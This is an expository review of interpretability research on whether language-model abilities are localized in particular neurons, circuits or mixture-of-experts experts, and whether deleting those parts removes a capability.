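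In one demonstration, the researchers zeroed more neurons, the top 5% for a domain, and asked Qwen2.5-32B how heat changes a rubber band. Without its language neurons, the model got the physics right but made grammatical errors. Without its physical-reasoning neurons, it wrote well-formed sentences but got the physics wrong. A double dissociation would look like this in open-ended writing, although a single question can't establish one.

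### What minimal pairs cancel out

Attribution patching can't detect a neuron that matters equally for both prompts. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on both "keys" and "key", and each unit of activation raises the preference for the right verb by 2. Its score is (5 − 5) × 2, or 0, even though switching it off would reduce that preference by 10, by the same straight-line estimate. Neurons that recognize words or keep track of the question could therefore be essential to all 46 tasks without ranking in the top 0.1% for any of them.

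The ablation with alternative activations has the same limitation, because it would replace this neuron's activation of 5 with another 5. The method also scored only feedforward neurons and left out attention. The domains could therefore share much of the model's machinery despite their low overlap. Han and colleagues show that the parts of the model which distinguish right from wrong answers differ between domains, which is a real form of specialization. They did not test whether a domain's neurons are sufficient for its tasks by switching off the rest of the model. They also changed activations only temporarily, during tests, and did not delete any neurons.

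Circuits give a better idea of how much is shared, because a circuit has to include everything a task needs. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for circuits in five dense models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Their circuits consist of connections between components, where a component is either an attention head (one of the parallel units that make up attention) or a whole feedforward network. They ranked the connections with a more accurate version of attribution patching, which measures the gradient at several points between the two prompts. They then kept the smallest set of top-ranked connections with a faithfulness of at least 85%, where

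faithfulness = (m<sub>C</sub> − m<sub>0</sub>)/(m − m<sub>0</sub>).

Here m is the intact model's preference for the right answer, m<sub>0</sub> is its preference when every activation comes from the alternative prompt, and m<sub>C</sub> is its preference when only the circuit keeps its original activations. If these are 0.8, −0.7 and 0.6, the faithfulness is 1.3/1.5, or 87%.

The circuits contained between 0.7% and 3% of the connections, but every circuit included all of the model's feedforward networks. Hanna and colleagues call this shared part an "MLP backbone" (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a feedforward network), and leaving it out cut each circuit to half its size or less. This is consistent with the results for individual neurons, since two tasks can use different neurons in the same feedforward network. When the researchers built circuits from whole components instead of connections,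 they needed about a quarter of the model per task. Circuits built from single neurons were closer to that size than to the 0.7% to 3% found for connections. Performing a task takes far more of a model than the top 0.1% of neurons that distinguish one answer from another.

### Is there a language module?

Hanna and colleagues built their circuits to test a distinction drawn by Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*. Formal linguistic competence is the ability to get the form of language right, as in grammar and word formation. Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which also takes reasoning and knowledge. In the human brain, a dedicated network handles formal competence. If language models have such a network, the circuits for different formal tasks should overlap a lot with each other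 and very little with the circuits for functional tasks.

The circuits did not separate clearly into formal and functional groups. The median overlap was 0.15 between formal tasks, 0.11 between functional tasks, and 0.11 between the two groups. Removing the shared backbone hardly changed this pattern. The use of sentences in the functional tasks does not fully explain it, because circuits for symbolic arithmetic and for repeating random tokens overlapped with the formal ones by a similar amount, 0.09 on average.

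A second measure gave more support for separation. Hanna and colleagues ran each task's circuit on the other tasks and found a median faithfulness of 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, compared with 0.01 and 0.05 across the two groups. Grouping the tasks by this measure separated the formal from the functional ones, most clearly for circuits of components or neurons. The researchers take this as evidence of partial separation. The modules are weak, however, because a circuit for one grammatical task typically recovered only about a tenth of the model's performance on another.

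Hanna and colleagues studied different models, units and tasks from Han and colleagues, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Han and colleagues add that "functional" covers several kinds of reasoning that the brain keeps apart, which would hide divisions among them. The results probably also depend on how much of the model is studied. Han and colleagues' domains looked far less distinct at a cutoff of 5% than at 0.1%, and Hanna and colleagues' circuits had to be large enough to do the task.

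Whether two grammatical tasks share units may also depend on how closely the tasks are related. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues studied 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models and found that different kinds of agreement depended on the same units (*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*).

### Earlier searches and a failed extension

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues studied specialization by measuring how well single neurons predicted the answers to 576 narrow questions, such as which of two senses a word had or whether a certain kind of statement was true. The best neurons in trained models did much better than the best in random models. The team also divided the neurons of T5, a dense model, into groups without changing its parameters, and found that neurons with similar functions tended to fall into the same groups. Disturbing the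 3% of groups most closely linked to a function reduced performance on it almost to guessing, and did more damage than disturbing the same number of individually chosen neurons. The group structure settled after about 15% of training, and the single neurons after about 75%.

A neuron can predict an answer without helping to produce it, so most later studies relied more on ablation. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) borrowed a procedure that neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain. They gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, and selected the units whose activations differed most between the two. Each unit was a single number in a token's vector after a layer, not a feedforward neuron.

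AlKhamissi and colleagues give examples from five models that produced gibberish when continuing "The quick brown fox" with the top 1% of these units set to zero. When the researchers instead zeroed the same number of random units, the models continued more or less normally. In language tests on ten models, zeroing just 0.125% of the units had a large effect. The same approach worked less well for other abilities. Zeroing units selected for reasoning had a selective effect in only three models, and zeroing units selected for social inference had one in four.

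Hanna and colleagues doubt that even the language result reveals a language network. A few units in these models have activations up to 20 times larger than others in their layer. Such outliers are likely to show large differences between any two conditions, and just rounding their values can ruin a model. Zeroing them would produce gibberish whatever their function. This is a strong objection, because a total loss of coherence shows that the units were important but not that they were important for language in particular.

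A follow-up by some of the same researchers supports the caution about reasoning. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. They selected social units by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about misleading photographs, and mathematical units by comparing hard sums with easy ones. Zeroing the top 1% of units did not harm the matching skill significantly more than zeroing random units did. On a mathematics test, zeroing the least active units did more damage than zeroing the selected ones. Zeroing the mathematical units also harmed social reasoning more than zeroing the social units did.

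Jamaa and colleagues suggest that their sets of examples were too narrow and that the relevant units may lie inside the layers. Han and colleagues looked inside the layers and selected neurons by estimated effect on the answer instead of by activity alone. Their better results fit this explanation, but part of the difference may come from their main ablation method, which pushes a model towards wrong answers and does more damage than zeroing. Social reasoning also remained their weakest domain.

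### Superposition

All of these methods look for abilities in neurons or other fixed units, but a model's features, the meaningful things it represents, may not match those units. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) point out that features don't correspond perfectly to neurons when neurons are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space.

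Two neurons, for example, can represent three features. The features could have the activations (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point in three evenly spaced directions. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the feature's corresponding number, adds the two results and sets negative totals to zero. If only the first feature is present, the three readings are 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are present together, each gives a reading of 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works well as long as features rarely occur together, which is true of most topics in text.

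Removing either neuron from such a network damages more than one feature. Without the second neuron, the first feature still gives a perfect reading, but the second and third both become (−0.5, 0) and can't be told apart. Without the first neuron, the first feature disappears, and the readings of the other two fall by about a quarter. In a large model, a neuron that ranks in the top 0.1% for arithmetic could also contribute to many other abilities, but too little to rank in the top 0.1% for any of them, so a comparison of top neurons would miss those contributions. Superposition would also help to explain why damage spreads as the cutoff is relaxed, though Han and colleagues' results don't rule out other causes.

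### Components that cut across neurons

Some researchers now look for separable parts in the weights without assuming that each part consists of whole neurons. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that splits a network's parameters into components that are added together. Each component can assign a value to every weight, so it can span many neurons and several layers. The method trains the components to add up to the original weights, to be simple, and to reproduce the network's output on any one input with as few of them as possible.

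Network 1, the sum-and-difference network whose hidden units each served both tasks, has a decomposition of this kind. The weights into its hidden units are

(1, 0; 0, 1) = (0.5, 0.5; 0.5, 0.5) + (0.5, −0.5; −0.5, 0.5),

where the semicolon separates the weights into the first hidden unit from those into the second. These components split the hidden activations along the two diagonals, as rotating the axes did earlier, so the first computes only the sum and the second only the difference. The two tasks are therefore separable in the weights, although each component involves both hidden units. The training procedure could discover this split only from inputs that use one component and not the other, because it distinguishes components by when the network needs them.

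Braun and colleagues recovered the known parts of several toy networks, including one with features in superposition and one whose computations were spread across layers. But their method required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) addressed both problems in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, which splits each weight matrix into many small pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. The new method learns to estimate which pieces matter for a given input, and randomly weakens the others to check that the output stays the same. They used it to decompose somewhat larger networks, though these were still far smaller than the models in Han and colleagues' study.

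An engineer could remove a component by subtracting it from the weights. In Network 1, subtracting the sum's component permanently removes the sum from the hidden layer. The subtraction changes the two existing weights into the hidden layer and adds two new connections, rather than deleting a block.

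## Mixture-of-experts models: divided parameters, shared competence

Dense models have no built-in blocks for their abilities, so researchers had to look for those abilities neuron by neuron. A mixture-of-experts model has built-in blocks called experts, which are many small feedforward networks that replace the single large one in most layers. A router sends each token to only a few of them. In *Are Mixture-of-Experts Modular?*, an invited conference talk, Min argues that these models are modular in design but not in function, because abilities such as chemistry and law are not divided among the experts.

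### Inside the layer

Each token reaches the layer as a vector x. The router multiplies x by a matrix W, which gives one score per expert, r = Wx. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

p<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>r<sub>i</sub></sup>/(e<sup>r<sub>1</sub></sup> + … + e<sup>r<sub>n</sub></sup>).

The layer uses only the k experts with the largest weights. If K is the set of these experts, the output is

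y = Σ<sub>i in K</sub> p<sub>i</sub>E<sub>i</sub>(x) + Σ<sub>j</sub> S<sub>j</sub>(x),

where E<sub>i</sub>(x) is the output of expert i. The S<sub>j</sub> are shared experts, which process every token and which some models lack.

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their weights are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If k is 2, the layer adds 0.64 times the first expert's output to 0.24 times the second's and skips the other two experts for this token. Some models rescale the chosen weights to add up to 1, which here gives 0.73 and 0.27. The next token may go to different experts, and every layer has its own router and experts.

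This design lets a model store a lot without using all of it on every token. Four models recur in the studies below:

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Routed experts active per token | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 60 | 4 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0 |

Training can leave some experts with almost nothing to do, so developers usually add a load-balancing penalty. A common one is

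n Σ f<sub>i</sub>q<sub>i</sub>,

where f<sub>i</sub> is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i and q<sub>i</sub> is its average weight. With four experts and one active per token, the penalty is 1 if the experts share the tokens and weight equally, and 4 if one expert gets everything. The penalty asks only for even use, not for a sensible division of topics.

### What stays shared

Dividing the feedforward networks leaves many shared parameters, through which every token passes:

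- the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, and the output layer, which turns the final vectors into predictions
- attention
- the normalization steps, which rescale the vectors
- the routers
- the shared experts, in models that have them
- any layers that remain dense, such as the first layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite

Experts in the same layer have no connections to each other, so by that standard the structure is highly modular. But they all take the same kind of vector as input and add their results to it, so one expert's output can reach every expert in later layers. Deleting experts also leaves the shared part of the model intact, including anything it has learned about the domain in question.

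### Three claims about an expert

People who call something a "chemistry expert" may mean any of three things:

- **Routing:** the router often chooses the expert for text about chemistry.
- **Dependence:** the model gets worse at chemistry if someone removes the expert.
- **Standalone use:** the model can still do chemistry if it keeps this expert, or a small group of experts, and loses the other routed ones.

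Dependence means that an expert is necessary for a subject, and standalone use means that it is sufficient, at least together with the shared parameters. Routing shows only that use of the expert correlates with the subject. Min's definition of functional modularity, the independent use of groups of experts, concerns standalone use. Deleting chemistry from a model instead requires that chemistry depend on the deleted experts and that other subjects not depend on them.

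### Which experts the router chooses

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, compared routing across the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They grouped the subjects into nine domains, averaged each expert's weight over the questions in a domain, and listed the top k experts in every layer. In OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the lists for different domains had an average intersection over union of about 0.87. Two lists of eight that differ by one expert score 0.78, so most of the lists were nearly identical, whereas they would have had little in common if each domain had its own experts.

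A few experts ranked near the top in almost every domain. Wang, Xu and colleagues call them a "standing committee". The committees had two to five members per layer but received a large share of the routing weight. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 routed experts received 70.5% of the weight, about 36 times as much per expert as the rest. This model also has two shared experts, which its designers added to handle common work so that the others could specialize.

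The method probably exaggerates the similarity. By default, the researchers recorded routing only at the last token of each question. On a multiple-choice test, that token is likely to belong to the same answer prompt in every domain. Committee membership also depended on k, the number of active experts. When the researchers reduced k from eight to six in OLMoE, only 39% of the original committee members remained.

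The examples of individual tokens suggest a reason for the overlap. The router repeatedly sent words such as "the", "in", "which" and "suppose" to the same committee members in at least three of the nine domains, while it spread technical terms over many experts. Common words appear in every subject, so two domains can have similar average routing even if their technical terms go to different experts.

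Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain routing by the geometry of the token vectors. The router only multiplies a vector by a matrix, so for two tokens with vectors x and x′,

‖Wx − Wx′‖ ≤ ‖W‖ ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖W‖ is the most by which the router can stretch a vector. If the vectors are close, the scores must be close too, and the tokens will tend to go to the same experts. The paper proves a tighter version of this limit and confirms the pattern in five models. Its abstract calls similar vectors both necessary and sufficient for similar routing, but its own data show only that they are sufficient. Tokens with quite different vectors sometimes received similar scores, because a router can ignore many of the ways in which vectors differ.

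Experts can still specialize under this account, which concerns where specialization comes from. If a model gives chemistry texts similar vectors, a linear router can send them to the same experts. Context also affects which experts the router chooses. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" went to mostly the same experts in everyday text and in computer code, but in later layers it went to increasingly different ones.

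Load balancing can interfere with this. Suppose every token's vector is μ + ξ, where μ is the same for all tokens and ξ varies. The scores are then Wμ + Wξ. If Wμ is larger for some experts than for others, it raises their scores on every token, which makes the load uneven. The penalty therefore pushes the router to make all the entries of Wμ equal, and adding the same number to every score changes neither the gating weights nor the choice of experts.

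The router thus learns to ignore what the tokens have in common. That is harmless if the tokens come from many kinds of text, but if the penalty applies to a small batch of only legal documents, the router learns to ignore that they are about law. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that this kind of problem explains why models lost their specialization in earlier work that balanced the load over small batches. They found signs of the suppression in gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with the penalty, but not in Trinity-Mini-Base, which was trained without it. The models' training also differed in other ways, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

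Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also give reasons for caution in interpreting routing patterns. When different models answered the same mathematics question, their experts overlapped by about 60%, no more than for different questions. The experts a model used to process a prompt did not predict the ones it used to generate the answer. In deeper layers, unrelated prompts sometimes activated almost identical experts, yet the experts idle at that stage mattered once the model began generating its answer. Removing experts that seem unused during prompt processing could therefore damage the model's answers.

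*RouterInterp* (2026) proposes that an expert handles a collection of "micro-domains", or narrow features from different subjects. This is the expert-level counterpart of a polysemantic neuron. Under this hypothesis, an expert could be the router's usual choice for one part of chemistry and for unrelated parts of law and sport, so knowing its role in chemistry would be little help in predicting the damage from removing it.

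### Which experts the model needs

To test whether the model depends on the standing committee or just uses it often, Wang, Xu and colleagues switched it off in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time and rescaled the weights of the remaining experts. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 39% to 12% when they did this in layer 2, 9% in layer 10 and 3% in layer 26. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the model had lost more than its knowledge. It also gave no answer to more than a third of the questions, up from 3%.

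The researchers acknowledge that they did not systematically compare removing the committee with removing random experts or other frequently chosen ones, so the committee may not be special. If it is, the result is discouraging for deletion, because the experts that contribute most in one domain would be the ones the model needs in every domain.

Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested more carefully whether routing statistics predict dependence. Developers who prune experts to save memory often rely on such statistics. The test covered OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and four statistics: how often the router chooses an expert, the expert's average weight when chosen, the size of its activations and how much they vary. For each statistic, at each of five layers per model, the procedure was:

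1. Pick 200 token positions in ordinary text from Wikipedia.
2. At each position, rank the active experts by the statistic.
3. Remove the highest-ranked expert by setting its output to zero, and measure how much the model's loss on the next token rises.
4. Restore it, remove the lowest-ranked expert, and measure again.

If the statistic is a useful guide, removing the highest-ranked expert should do more damage. After correction for the number of tests, it did not reliably do so in any of the 60 combinations of model, layer and statistic. The average difference in damage was always less than 0.23 of its standard deviation, and its sign varied from layer to layer.

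Engmann and colleagues then ranked the experts by their weight for the particular token instead of their average weight over the text. This ranking predicted the damage only in the last layer of OLMoE, and only weakly (0.231 standard deviations). Because the test detected this effect, a lack of data is a less likely explanation for the other results.

In OLMoE, they also removed several of the eight active experts at once, starting with those of highest weight. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so one can convert a rise in loss into a typical fall in that probability:

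| Layer of OLMoE | Active experts removed | Rise in loss | Typical fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 7, 8 or 9 | 7 of 8 | less than 0.083 | less than 8% |
| 15 (the last) | 2 of 8 | 0.155 | 14% |
| 15 (the last) | 7 of 8 | 0.431 | 35% |

In the earlier layers, almost any choice of experts to remove would look harmless. Engmann and colleagues think that this redundancy, rather than a good choice of experts, explains why pruning by routing statistics often works. One possible cause is that early experts change the token's vector very little. Removing one expert changed the vector 41 times as much in the last layer as in the first. This can't be the whole explanation, because the changes grew similarly in Qwen1.5-MoE, yet its last layer did not stand out.

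Differences between the experiments could explain why these results seem to conflict with the collapse of DeepSeek-V2-Lite when it lost a few experts in layer 2. Engmann and colleagues removed experts at one token position and didn't replace them. Wang, Xu and colleagues shifted the removed experts' weight to experts the router had ranked lower, apparently throughout the text, and scored whole answers. Small errors at every token can add up, and an unsuitable expert with a large weight may do more harm than no expert. The audit also measured how well the models predicted general text, so it can't establish whether a model's ability in chemistry or law depends on particular experts.

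Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, came closer to testing that. For each narrow kind of fact they studied, such as the capital of a country, they found the 100 neurons that contributed most to the correct answer, ranked the experts by how many of these neurons each contained, and blocked the highest-ranked experts. The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks. The correct answer scores 1 if the model ranks it first, 1/2 if second, and so on.

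| Kind of fact | Qwen1.5-MoE intact | Without top 5 | Without top 10 | OLMoE intact | Without top 5 | Without top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace suggested by a name | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Capital of a country | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Language of a country | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Colour inside a fruit | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
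| Category of an object | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

Qwen1.5-MoE has 1,440 routed experts across its 24 layers. Removing ten of them cut its score on capitals by nearly half, a large effect for so few experts, but barely lowered its score on languages. Li and colleagues attribute the model's greater resistance to its depth and shared expert, but a comparison of two models that differ in many ways can't establish that. OLMoE's top five experts were all in layers 12 to 15, which fits the audit's finding that the last layer mattered most.

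Even the largest of these losses left part of the ability intact. The table also doesn't show whether the losses were selective, because each row gives only the damage to the facts used to choose the experts. Some damage to other facts is likely, because one expert in Qwen1.5-MoE and one in OLMoE each ranked in the top five for birthplaces, capitals and languages.

### Specialization inside and across experts

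An expert contains many neurons, and different neurons may serve different domains. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for specialization among these neurons in six models. They score neuron i of an expert on a set of texts as

I<sub>i</sub> = √(Σ (p a<sub>i</sub>)<sup>2</sup>) × ‖v<sub>i</sub>‖,

where the sum runs over all tokens, p is the router's weight for the expert (zero if it isn't chosen), a<sub>i</sub> is the neuron's activation and v<sub>i</sub> contains the weights out of it. The score measures how much the neuron adds to the tokens' vectors.

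They used nine groups of text covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, some split into multiple-choice and free-form versions. They divided each group's documents in half and picked the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each half. The two halves of a group shared 58 to 74% of their top neurons, while different groups shared 15 to 24%. Random sets would share about 6%.

These percentages are not directly comparable to the 23% and 6% that Han and colleagues found in dense models, because that study compared different tasks within a domain, a harder test than comparing two halves of one collection of documents. Text format also contributed to the difference between groups. Multiple-choice and free-form versions of similar material shared only 35% of their top neurons.

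The division of top neurons between groups only partly matched the boundaries between experts. Between 28 and 40% of a group's top neurons were exclusive to that group. For each group, 13 to 23% of the experts held more of these exclusive neurons than expected from the experts' overall share, and these experts together held 66 to 83% of the group's exclusive neurons. The router also used them more for their own group than for the others, by 4 to 26 percentage points of all routing choices.

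This helps reconcile the conflicting reports about routing. An expert can hold unusually many mathematics neurons, and receive more mathematics than other text, while also holding neurons for medicine and code. Deleting that expert would remove all of these neurons. Deleting every expert with an unusual concentration of mathematics neurons would still leave between a sixth and a third of the neurons exclusive to mathematics, and many that mathematics shares with other groups.

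Deleting individual neurons would be more precise, but the score measures the size of a neuron's contribution rather than its effect on the answer. However, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues report that ablating a domain's top neurons shows that the model relies on them. They also found that the ranking of neurons kept changing during the main stage of training, when the ranking of experts was already fairly stable. Zhang and colleagues had seen the same pattern in a dense model, where groups of neurons stabilized before individual neurons did.

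### Running on a few experts

Li and colleagues tested how few experts Qwen1.5-MoE could use per token. They counted how often the correct answer was among the model's ten likeliest:

| Experts in use for each token | Correct answer in top ten (%) |
|---|---|
| Shared expert and four routed experts (normal) | 85 |
| Shared expert and the router's first choice | 82 |
| Shared expert and the router's second choice | 4 |
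| Shared expert only | 3 |
| The router's first two choices, no shared expert | 0 |

The routed experts were useless without the shared expert, which was almost useless by itself. The router's first choice was also essential, although the audit found that an expert's weight did not predict the damage from removing it in this model. But the audit removed only one expert in one layer, while removing the first choice in every layer leaves no intact layers to compensate.

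In this experiment, the model needed only one routed expert at a time, but it could choose a different one for every token and layer, so all 60 experts in a layer still had to be available. The experiment therefore doesn't establish standalone use, which requires a fixed group of experts that serves a whole domain.

### EMO: experts that work in groups

In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a model to use related experts for related text, without labeling the training data by subject. Because a document usually stays within one domain, they required all tokens in a document to choose their experts from the same limited pool during training.

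If a document has T tokens and token t gives expert i the weight p<sub>t</sub>(i), the pool D consists of the d experts with the largest averages

(1/T) Σ<sub>t</sub> p<sub>t</sub>(i).

The weights outside the pool become zero, and those inside it become

p̂<sub>t</sub>(i) = p<sub>t</sub>(i)/Σ<sub>j in D</sub> p<sub>t</sub>(j).

Each token then uses the k experts with the largest new weights. In the earlier example, a token had weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If the rest of the document gives most weight to the second and fourth experts and d is 2, the token can't use the first expert, which had its largest weight, and its weights for the second and fourth become 0.88 and 0.12. With a pool of k experts, every token in the document would use the same experts, while a pool of all the experts would give an ordinary mixture-of-experts model.

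Pool size and load balancing both turned out to matter. With d fixed at 32, a trial model did worse when it used more experts, scoring 36.6% on MMLU with 32 and 33.6% with all 128. The researchers therefore drew a new d at random for each document, and the trial model's score with all its experts rose to 38.1%. When the load-balancing penalty is applied over only a few documents, it pushes each document's tokens to spread across the experts, which conflicts with restricting them to a pool. Applying it over many more documents at once made training stable, because the documents could use different pools and still balance the load overall.

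EMO has 14 billion parameters, of which a token uses about 1 billion. Each layer has 127 routed experts and one shared expert, with eight active per token. Wang, Bhagia and Min trained it on 1 trillion tokens, followed by a short final phase of 50 billion, and trained a standard model with the same architecture and data for comparison. With all experts available, the two models scored:

| Test | Standard model | EMO |
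|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests (average) | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers (average) | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 13.9 | 12.0 |

The researchers describe EMO as matching the standard model. It scored slightly higher on MMLU but 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on the other four tests. These losses are small, though the loss on GSM8K is about a seventh of the standard model's score.

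To build a smaller model for a domain, they ran a few sample questions from it, ranked the experts in each layer by average weight, kept the best ones and discarded the rest. A single sample was enough if it included several worked examples. They did this separately for 16 categories of MMLU, 13 of MMLU-Pro and GSM8K. EMO's average scores, without further training, were:

| Experts kept per layer | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
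|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 18.2 | 11.0 |
| 32 (25%) | 41.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 |
| 16 (12.5%) | 39.9 | 16.6 | 12.2 |
| 8 (6.25%) | 36.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 |

EMO lost about 1 point when it kept 25% of its experts and about 3 when it kept 12.5%. The standard model lost about 10 and 15 points. On MMLU, a loss of 15 points would leave the standard model at about 27%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. EMO's losses also look somewhat larger when measured against guessing. Its full MMLU score is 17.8 points above that baseline, and with 12.5% of the experts it keeps 14.9 of those points, or 84%. *EMO* (2026), Ai2's announcement of its own model, reasonably describes this as "near full-model performance".

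The success depended more on how the model was trained than on how the researchers chose the experts. A more elaborate selection method helped the standard model somewhat when many experts remained, but not when few did. Random groups of experts did badly in both models as the groups got smaller. The researchers also took the standard model, already trained on 1 trillion tokens, and used document pools only in the final phase of training. Keeping 25% of the experts then lowered its MMLU score by 3.5 points, so late training with pools can add some of this modularity, but less than using them from the start.

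The router's choices changed as intended. When Wang, Bhagia and Min grouped tokens by their routing, the standard model's groups corresponded to kinds of word, such as prepositions and proper names, while EMO's corresponded to subjects, such as health, news reporting and American politics. EMO's routing also differed more between types of web page than the standard model's did, especially in later layers.

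EMO's subsets did worse on the "other" category of MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a mixture of leftover subjects. In an earlier version trained on 130 billion tokens, the subsets fell behind models of the same size trained from scratch. The researchers left this category out of their averages because it isn't a specific domain. They take the weak result as evidence that abilities are localized in EMO, since a small group of experts can't cover a broad mixture. That is plausible, but excluding the category means the averages describe only domains that suit the method.

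### What is left after deleting the subset

EMO's results show that a group of experts, together with the shared parameters, is nearly sufficient for a domain, but not that the group is necessary. Testing necessity would require the reverse experiment, such as deleting the 32 experts chosen for biology and testing the remaining model on biology and everything else. Wang, Bhagia and Min did not do this, and nobody appears to have published such a test since. Their paper mentions switching off subsets of experts only as a future possibility, for instance to remove gambling and adult content from a child's application or to restrict access to biomedical knowledge.

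The result of deleting the experts is hard to predict from the reported experiments. Small random groups of experts scored close to chance, so knowledge of biology can't be equally available in every part of the model. But deleting 32 experts would leave 96 in each layer, including many that the router ranked just below the cutoff. EMO's training never penalizes those experts for learning biology, unlike training that prepares a block for removal. Attention and the shared expert would also remain.

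Damage to other subjects is easier to foresee. With 32 experts for each of MMLU's 16 categories and only 128 experts in a layer, each expert belongs on average to four categories' subsets. This overlap does no harm when someone keeps one subset and discards the rest, but deleting one subset also removes experts from other subjects' subsets. Smaller subsets would overlap less, but deleting the biology subset would then leave more experts that could still hold knowledge of biology.

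This test could be quick, because Wang, Bhagia and Min have released both EMO and the standard model. It would need random deletions of the same size as a control. It would also need further training on biology after the deletion, because a low score immediately afterwards may understate what the model can do. Wang, Bhagia and Min gave their subsets further training, which raised a 16-expert subset's score on GSM8K from 12.2 to 28.3, slightly above the full model's 27.8 after the same treatment.

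### Experts with assigned specialties

Designers can also decide in advance what each expert should do. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata et al., 2025) divides the layers of an existing language model into four experts modelled on networks in the human brain, including ones for language, logic and social reasoning. It then trains the model further in stages meant to give each expert its specialty. Users can steer the model by sending tokens to a particular expert, for example to favour social over logical reasoning.

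AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues report that removing an expert substantially lowers scores on tests that require its specialty. On a set of mathematics problems, removing the logic expert lowered the score significantly, while removing the social expert raised it slightly. This is direct evidence that performance on these problems depended on the logic expert and not on the social expert. It is only half of a double dissociation, which would also require a social task with the reverse pattern.

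AlKhamissi (2026) reports in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* that the model equals or beats comparable models on reasoning tests, and does better still without its least relevant expert. For some tests, however, the higher score is the best result from removing either no expert or one. It therefore can't be lower than the intact model's score, and part of the gain may come from choosing the best of several results.

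Removing the language expert, however, caused a large drop on every test, and the researchers left it out of their main analysis of removals, according to an earlier project page for *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*. Han and colleagues found that altering the language neurons in their dense models barely affected reasoning, but they altered only a small set of neurons that distinguished right from wrong grammar. A whole language expert probably handles many of the ordinary words in any problem. The other abilities depend on it much as they depend on shared parameters, even though the designers assigned it a single specialty.

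## Does deleting parameters remove a capability?

Suppose a developer deletes the logic expert from a model like AlKhamissi's, sees the mathematics score fall, and announces that the model can no longer do mathematics. The announcement goes further than the test result and depends on four premises:

1. Deleting the block lowers the score on tests of the capability.
2. The score fell because the block held something the capability needs, and not because the deletion damaged the model in general.
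3. Nothing left in the model can do the task by another route.
4. The remaining model can't regain the capability at much less cost than learning it afresh.

"Removed" can mean at least three things. In the weakest sense, the test score fell, and premise 1 is enough to show this. In a stronger sense, the model can't do the task in any form anyone has tested, which also requires premise 3. It can also mean that the model has no head start over one that never trained on the subject, which is the concern of premise 4. Premise 2 makes the loss specific to the capability.

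Neither of the two stronger senses implies the other. A model might fail every test of a skill and still relearn it from a handful of examples. A model that never trained on news articles, and so has no head start from them, might still write passable ones from what it learned elsewhere. Which sense matters depends on the purpose. A company that has promised to withdraw someone's data needs a model with no head start from that data. A developer who wants to keep users from a dangerous skill mainly needs the model to fail at it, but also needs premise 4 if those users can train the model further.

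### Reading a lower score

Accuracy is a coarse measure of what a deletion did. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.55 and the wrong one 0.45. A small change that swaps these numbers turns a correct answer into a mistake, although the model has lost very little. If the probabilities start at 0.99 and 0.01, a deletion can change them to 0.6 and 0.4 without affecting accuracy. Measuring the probability of the right answer as well would show that the first change is small and the second is large.

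A very low score may also mean that the model can no longer answer in the required format, as probably happened when DeepSeek-V2-Lite lost a few experts and scored well below chance.

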